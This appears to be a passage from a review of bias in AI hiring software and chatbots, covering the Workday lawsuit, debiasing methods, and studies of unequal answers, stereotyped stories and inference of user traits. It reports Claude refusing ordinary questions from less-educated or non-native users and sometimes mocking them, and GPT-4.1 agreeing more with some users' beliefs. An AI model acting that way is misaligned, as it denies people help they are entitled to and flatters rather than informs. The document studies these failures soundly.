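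Mobley sued Workday as an "agent" of the employers, since it had neither employed him nor considered employing him, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on that basis (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). The court has allowed claims of disparate impact and rejected claims that Workday meant to discriminate. In May 2025 it provisionally let applicants over 40 join a collective action over age discrimination. Workday had warned that this could mean contacting hundreds of millions of people, since its system had recorded about 1.1 billion rejected applications in the relevant period (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025).

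On 22 June 2026 the judge allowed most of the newer claims to proceed. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that one of these claims concerns proxies for disability, such as gaps in an applicant's employment history. The judge dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

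The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. The plaintiffs asked for a class action in September 2026. On 10 November, Workday opposed it and asked the court to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people, that each employer decides which features to switch on and whom to reject, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include ages. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

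Most job applications fail. In 2024, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's system and employers made about 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications. That weakens Workday's point that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. Those results would be common whether or not the features mattered. To learn whether the features matter, someone would have to compare how often similar applicants succeeded with and without them.

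The case mostly concerns older software, although it is often discussed together with the tests of language models. It covers six years and three tools. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting, Spotlight grades how well an application fits the requirements, and Fetch finds past applicants who might suit a new job. The filings as reported do not show that these tools were generative during most of that time. Spotlight is now at least partly generative. Workday (2026) announced in August that a language model would take over Spotlight's matching of basic qualifications and its final grades, and would generate a plain-language explanation of each match for the recruiter.

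Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* presents a bias test completed on 20 March 2026, using grades given between September 2025 and February 2026. Those grades came from the system that the language model replaced, so the test does not show employers whether the new version is biased.

### What reduces the gaps

Hiding names is easy and removes the signal that the paired tests measure. But Karvonen and Marks found that models also responded to subtler clues, such as the college an applicant had attended, and that their written reasoning gave no sign of it, so a recruiter who reads the model's explanation would not notice the bias. Spotlight's plain-language explanations may be useful for checking facts, but they can't be the only safeguard.

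Telling the model to be fair is equally easy, but in Karvonen and Marks' experiments it worked in the simple tests and failed in the realistic ones. They had more success changing the model's internal calculations. They compared how the model represented names associated with different races and sexes, found the pattern of numbers that separated them, and neutralised that pattern while the model read an application. The gaps usually fell below 1 per cent and always below 2.5 per cent, with little loss of general ability. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a closed model from another company cannot use it. It also addresses only the model's response to race and sex, and would not by itself change a tendency to favour long posts about the news.

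FACTER, a method from 2025, tries to make a language model's recommendations fairer by changing only the model's instructions. It checks whether the model recommends very different things to people who have similar histories but belong to different groups. Each recommendation gets a score that rises with this difference and with the distance from what the user chose. A score above a threshold counts as a violation. When violations repeat, the software adds a rule to the instructions, for example to avoid recommending romance films to women. Its developers reported that violations on MovieLens data fell from 112 to 5.

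Miró López-Feliu, van Loo and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing FACTER*, rebuilt the method and found that most of the improvement came from the threshold, which rises after every violation:

new threshold = 0.95 × old threshold + 0.05 × score of the violation

If the threshold starts at 1 and the software records 20 violations with a score of 1.6, the threshold rises to about 1.38. A recommendation that scores 1.3 then no longer counts as a violation, though it is as unequal as before. On the MovieLens data, the researchers counted 43 violations without FACTER and 9 with it. When they kept the original threshold, they still counted 35 with FACTER. A plain instruction to be fair, without FACTER, resulted in 41 violations, and it did slightly better than FACTER when the model had to rank a fixed list of films.

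The original paper and its code left some steps unclear, and the reproduction's recommendations were far less accurate than the published ones. This makes comparison with the original figures unreliable, but it does not undermine the finding about the threshold, which comes from counting the same system's violations in two ways. The rules are also questionable, because a woman who loves romance films gets worse recommendations if the software tells the model not to recommend them to women.

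Miró López-Feliu and colleagues also warn that FACTER's second test used Amazon film reviews, which contain no information about the reviewers' age, sex or occupation. Following earlier work, the researchers assigned these labels at random, in the proportions found in MovieLens, so reviewers labelled as women have, on average, the same tastes and histories as those labelled as men. The test can therefore show whether a model changes its list when someone changes a label, but not whether real women get worse recommendations.

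## From 2023: chatbots' answers, portrayals and inferences about their users

Language models also talk to people directly, and a chatbot can give some users worse answers than others. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, tested six of OpenAI's models for this by changing the user's name. ChatGPT can remember names, and at the time it had access to the user's name in about 15 per cent of chats.

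The OpenAI researchers took 1.1 million real requests by ChatGPT subscribers. They had the models answer each one as if it came from people with different first names, using names that Americans associate with a particular sex or race. They used only the first message of each chat, since a different reply could have changed the rest of the conversation. GPT-4o, one of the six models, then compared the answers.

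In a random sample of chats with GPT-4o mini, the quality of the answers did not differ significantly by sex or race. The researchers did find some stereotyping. One person had asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. A model that suggests teaching projects to Mary and engineering projects to John may be stereotyping them, but it may also have picked each meaning at random. The measure therefore subtracts the pairs of answers that go the other way:

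net stereotype rate = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

If a model chooses teaching half the time for everyone, a quarter of the pairs fit the stereotype and a quarter reverse it, so the net rate is zero. If it chooses teaching for 60 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, 36 per cent of the pairs fit the stereotype and 16 per cent reverse it, so the net rate is 20 per cent.

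For gender, the newer models' net rate was below 0.1 per cent on random requests. The rate was highest for story writing, at over 2 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and under 1 per cent for the others. These rates are based on GPT-4o's ratings, which correlated closely with human ratings for gender stereotypes (0.86) but much less for stereotypes about Hispanic people (0.34), so the gender results are more reliable than those for race.

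### Users with less education or weaker English

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a much less reassuring conclusion in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B a short biography of the user, followed by a multiple-choice question. They used 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams.

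All three models answered significantly fewer of the misconception questions correctly when the user's biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. The declines were smaller on the science questions, and GPT-4's were not significant. Accuracy fell most for non-native speakers with little education.

Claude also refused to answer these users almost 11 per cent of the time, compared with 3.6 per cent when it was given no user biography. The other two models showed no such increase. When Claude refused less educated users, its language was condescending or mocking 44 per cent of the time, and it sometimes imitated broken English. Claude answered the same questions correctly for other people, so a reluctance to guess does not explain the refusals.

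The biographies are the study's weak point. A language model wrote most of them, and few people introduce themselves with a life story before asking about science. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies can be right, because first names suggest sex and race, while the biographies stated people's education and command of English. Eloundou and colleagues also kept the wording of each request the same, so their method could not detect worse answers to people who write differently.

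Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested how much the source of information about a user matters. They conveyed the user's age, gender or race to seven models in six ways, then asked for things like medical advice, salary suggestions and moral verdicts. They made 24 comparisons between groups for each way. The table shows three of the six ways.

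| How the model learned about the user | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| A name in the system prompt (the chatbot's background instructions) | 1 of 24 |
| An earlier conversation written by a real person | 9 of 24 |
| The user's own statement, such as "I am a woman" | 20 of 24 |

Weeber and colleagues suggest that models treat such a statement as a request for a tailored answer. Tailoring may help when someone wants clothing advice, but it is hard to defend when the question is whether a medical claim is true. When models judged medical claims or gave moral verdicts, their accuracy could be more than 5 percentage points lower for non-binary users than for men.

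The direction of a gap can also depend on how a user's race is signalled. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, used 14.8 million prompts about health, pay and law, and included GPT-5.2, a newer model than the other studies tested. Names and earlier conversations produced almost no average difference between Black and white users, but African American English and explicit labels often did. GPT-5.2's legal advice favoured Black users with some of these signals and white users with others. Testing with names alone can therefore miss unequal treatment, while testing with explicit labels alone can find more of it than most users would experience.

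### How large the gaps are in ordinary conversations

People usually reveal who they are gradually, through what they write. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney et al., 2025) found that these cues were enough to change models' advice. For example, the models recommended lower salaries to non-white users and applied different standards of care to people of different ethnicities with the same symptoms.

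Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, confirmed that such differences exist but found them small. They added the same questions to thousands of real conversations and compared three models' answers across groups of users. Where salary advice differed significantly, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged $342 a year and never exceeded $883. On yes-or-no questions about health, law, politics and benefits, the largest gap was about 5 percentage points.

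Differences between individual conversations were far larger, up to $20,000 in recommended salary. The topic of the earlier conversation best predicted the recommendation. Someone who had been discussing a job search could get different salary advice from someone who had been discussing travel, whatever their age or gender. Topic is partly a proxy for group membership, but most of the variation was between people in the same group. The advice is still defective, because a person's holiday plans have no bearing on what an employer should pay.

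### Memory and personalization

Many chatbots now store facts about their users, which makes a test on a blank chat less realistic. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 people ask ChatGPT or Gemini the same questions from their own accounts. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash directly for companies to recommend, Tesla appeared 93 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent in participants' own accounts. The participants were Black and white men and women in equal numbers, but the main results compare testing methods rather than these groups.

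In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared groups using invented user profiles. They gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding, in which the model must say, for example, how a man will feel about an unexpected promotion. The profile described the user, not the man in the question, so it should not have affected the answer. Adding a profile significantly changed the scores of 11 models, usually for the worse.

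Six of the models did significantly better when the user was wealthy and well connected than when the user faced hardship, and one did better for the disadvantaged user. DeepSeek-R1 scored 81.6 per cent for advantaged users and 76.6 per cent for disadvantaged ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a smaller gap, scoring 80.1 and 77.4 per cent. It had scored 90.9 per cent without a profile, so having one in memory lowered its score for both kinds of user by more than the gap between them. The test had only 33 questions after the researchers removed those whose answer might depend on the user. Claude's gap is therefore less than one question on average, and a different set of questions might give a different result.

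Fang and colleagues also trained two small models to ignore irrelevant details about the user. In one model, the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged profiles shrank from 1.7 to 0.4 points. In the other, advantaged profiles went from 5.5 points ahead to 2.3 points behind. Both models became slightly worse at following instructions.

A chatbot can also give everyone a complete answer and still treat people differently. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) reports that two models were equally willing to answer people of different identities, but that the tone and other aspects of their replies varied with identity. In *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026), ChatGPT's mental health advice stayed complete and practical when users disclosed an LGBTQIA+ identity, but it brought that identity into its explanations and sometimes stereotyped the user. People may not want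 their identity raised when they ask about something else, such as how to sleep better.

Agreement can also be a disservice. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) reports, as an exploratory result, that GPT-4.1 agreed with women's stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than with men's. If a belief is mistaken, the user who gets more agreement gets worse help.

*Biased or Personalized?* (2026) studied 20 people who used ChatGPT to develop software. They generally liked it to remember their project but disliked irrelevant personal details carrying over from other chats.

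### Writing in a second language

Many people use chatbots in English although it is not their first language. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real Chinese requests for writing help and had a model translate each one into several English versions. The versions differed in the skill shown in content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation), on a scale from 1 to 4. They collected answers from 34 models that anyone can download.

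The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers. But poorly organized requests with a limited vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weaknesses, which is a disadvantage for people who use chatbots to write better English. Each one-point improvement in a quality of the request raised the answer's rating by between 0.04 and 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Making a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.21 points. If every step has the same effect, going from the lowest to the highest level on the most influential quality would add 0.42 points, as much as making the model a hundred times larger.

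Part of this effect may come from the substance of the requests rather than their wording. For low "content", the translating model had instructions to make ideas vague and undeveloped, and vague requests get worse answers in any language. However, mechanics also had one of the larger effects, and a spelling mistake usually doesn't change the meaning. A model also wrote the less fluent requests to imitate learners' English, so the study needs repeating with requests that learners wrote themselves.

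### Other languages and the price of tokens

Users who write in their own language can face a different disadvantage. Language models process text in pieces called tokens. The software that divides the text has a fixed vocabulary, built from common letter strings in its training text. A common English word is usually one token, but a word in a language that was rare in that text may need several, sometimes one for each letter or even part of a letter.

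Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, and a model can take in only a limited number at once. If a conversation takes 1,000 tokens in English and 3,000 in Tamil, the Tamil speaker pays three times as much and reaches the limit three times as fast. In 2023, Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Larger vocabularies can reduce the difference, so the figure for an older model may not apply to a newer one.

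Output quality also depends on how much text in a language the developers had for training. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tests models by having them translate a passage through other languages and back, then comparing the result with the original. Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 for languages with a lot of available text and 89.9 for those with a moderate amount, including some from South and Southeast Asia. The gap between the two groups is now small for the best models, but models have generally done worse in languages with very little text.

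### Half a million stories

Chatbots also portray people in the stories they write. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) collected 500,000 short stories from five models available in 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The 100 prompts covered school, work and personal relationships in the United States and never mentioned race, gender or sexuality. Half of them paired a dominant character with a subordinate one, such as a star student who helps a struggling classmate, and the other half involved no difference in status.

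Most characters had only a first name, so the researchers estimated race from the records of 27 million Florida voters:

chance of a race, given a name = voters with that name and race ÷ all voters with that name

In these voter records, 72.3 per cent of people called Maria are Latino, so each Maria in a story counts as 0.723 of a Latino character, and the remaining 0.277 is divided among the other groups. The records have no category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent and no separate one for Pacific Islanders, so for these groups the researchers used the names and countries of people on Wikipedia.

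Their first measure, omission, uses the stories without a difference in status:

representation ratio = group's share of characters ÷ group's share of the US population

White characters made up between 71 and 84 per cent of the total, depending on the model and subject. In stories about work, the typical ratio of a group's share of characters to its share of the population was 1.34 for white characters and 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African ones. Non-binary characters appeared about a tenth as often as their share of the population would suggest.

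The second measure, subordination, uses the stories with unequal roles:

subordination ratio = group's share of subordinate characters ÷ group's share of dominant characters

A ratio above 1 means a group appears more often in the weaker role. The raw counts for some common names in the school stories show how lopsided the split between roles was.

| Name, with its most likely group | Star student | Struggling student |
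|---|---|---|
| Sarah (white) | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John (white) | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria (Latino) | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan (Latino) | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal (Black) | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed (Middle Eastern or North African) | 0 | 134 |
| Amari (Black) | 1,251 | 2 |

The five models wrote 75,000 of these stories, and nearly one in five of the struggling students was called Maria. Amari is an exception that came from a single model, PaLM 2, which repeatedly used the name for star students.

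For the third measure, stereotyping, two of the researchers read a selection of stories and sorted the recurring patterns. In one story by Claude 2.0, Maria has just moved from Mexico, and John tutors her in Spanish, her native language. In one by GPT-4, Ahmed comes from Cairo and struggles with English until an American classmate rescues him. These examples help in understanding the ratios, but they don't show how common each stereotype was across the half-million stories. Shieh and colleagues cite psychological research in which reminders of such stereotypes lowered people's performance, but they did not test how these stories affect readers.

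### Objections to the names and the ratios

A first name is weak evidence of race. Someone called Joy could belong to any group, and the proportions in Florida may not hold elsewhere. The method can also miss small groups. If a model wrote about a Native American called John, he would be counted as almost entirely white, because most Johns in Florida are white, so some of the apparent absence of Native American characters could come from the method. These problems matter less for names like Juan and Ahmed, since the study is concerned with what a name suggests to readers.

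Ratios have a different problem, which is that they become enormous when the divisor is close to zero. Ahmed was never a star student, so calculating his ratio would have meant dividing by zero, and the researchers adjusted the counts in such cases. The usual adjustment adds 1 to each count, which gives 135 ÷ 1, or 135. Had Ahmed been the star in just two of the 75,000 stories, the ratio would have been 67. The study's most dramatic figure, a ratio of about 1,309 for Latino male students in Claude 2.0's stories, is fragile for the same reason. The imbalance itself is not in doubt, since Claude portrayed Juan as a struggling student 1,380 times and a star student once, according to Shieh and colleagues' 2025 conference summary.

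That summary uses the same stories from 2023, so it provides no evidence about newer models. Eloundou and colleagues found low stereotype rates in later models, but their test compares the answers that different users get, so it would find no stereotyping in a model that told every user the same story about John tutoring Maria.

### Guessing who wrote a text

A language model can also infer things about people from what they write, so it could be used to watch them. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues asked models to guess details such as age, sex, location and place of birth from real Reddit users' comments. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. People reveal such details without meaning to, for example by complaining about a particular tram line, which identifies their city, or by mentioning that they watched the moon landing, which gives a rough age.

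Models are much less accurate when they have less text from a user. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a strong Chinese model, to infer seven characteristics of a user from one conversation with a chatbot. On a scale where 100 is perfect, it scored 58.6 for gender, compared with 49.8 for always guessing the largest group. For ethnicity it scored 68.4, below the 73.2 for always guessing the largest group. It tended to guess that users were male, young and native speakers of English. An organisation with years of someone's posts can therefore learn much more than one with a single chat, and wrong inferences may mostly affect people outside the majority.

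Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department was using AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for apparent support of Hamas or other groups it lists as terrorist. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had banned a user with apparent links to the Chinese government who had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for tracking the travel of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

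The Uyghur proposal openly singled out an ethnic group, so its purpose is clear without statistics. The American reviews are harder to assess. They target foreign students by design, but the scrutiny would also be unequal among those students if the software flagged, say, Arab students more often than others who had posted similar things. Axios's report did not make this comparison, which would require the posts, the flags and an independent judgement of whether each flag was right. Models have shown prejudice against African American English, which is a reason to check for disparities by dialect and language as well as nationality.

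### Whether a general-purpose model can be fair

Most fairness measures assume a system that performs one task. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that these measures cannot show a general-purpose language model to be fair, no matter how good the data become.

The simplest remedy, hiding group membership from the software, is impossible because signs of it appear throughout the text the models learn from. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Alice, who grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. Without the mention of Portugal, the sentence no longer makes sense. Removing subtler signs of who wrote a text, such as dialect, would distort it even more.

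Measures of exposure have a similar difficulty. If someone asks a chatbot for coffee shops in San Francisco, an auditor can check which shops it recommends. If someone asks how to roast coffee, the chatbot may take the answer from several websites and send no visitors to any of them. Dividing exposure equally among those websites would then be meaningless.

Measuring error rates and calibration requires a defined population and a definite outcome. For COMPAS, these were the defendants of Broward County and their later arrests. An email or bedtime story written by a chatbot has no such outcome, so it can't be counted as a false positive. Fairness requirements also conflict between uses, because a model that ignored sex would suit a lender but could be dangerous for a doctor with a pregnant patient. And since companies build products from several models, each model could pass its own fairness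 test while the product treated people unfairly.

This is a good argument against certifying a model as fair in general, though not a mathematical proof, as Anthis and colleagues acknowledge. People can still test a particular use, just as a bank can test the lending formula it puts in a spreadsheet even though nobody can certify the spreadsheet itself as fair. Anthis and colleagues recommend tests designed for specific settings and more information from companies about how people use their models. The paired résumé tests fit this approach because an employer can define both the applicants and the decision.

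However, the tests have to resemble real use. Many standard bias tests use short templates, for instance to check whether a model associates "nurse" with "she". In 2024, Kristian Lum and several colleagues compared such tests with more realistic tasks, measuring gender bias in bedtime stories, descriptions of people and English lessons that models wrote. The standard tests were no better than chance at identifying the model that was least biased on the realistic tasks.

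Testing a model only once can also mislead. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) put bias-test questions to several models 20 times each. On average, Gemma 3 gave its most common answer 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 73.4 per cent for Llama 3. For at least one question, Claude Sonnet 4 gave its most common answer only 55 per cent of the time. If a model answers a question about a Black woman one way 11 times and another way 9 times, an auditor who asks once could report either result.
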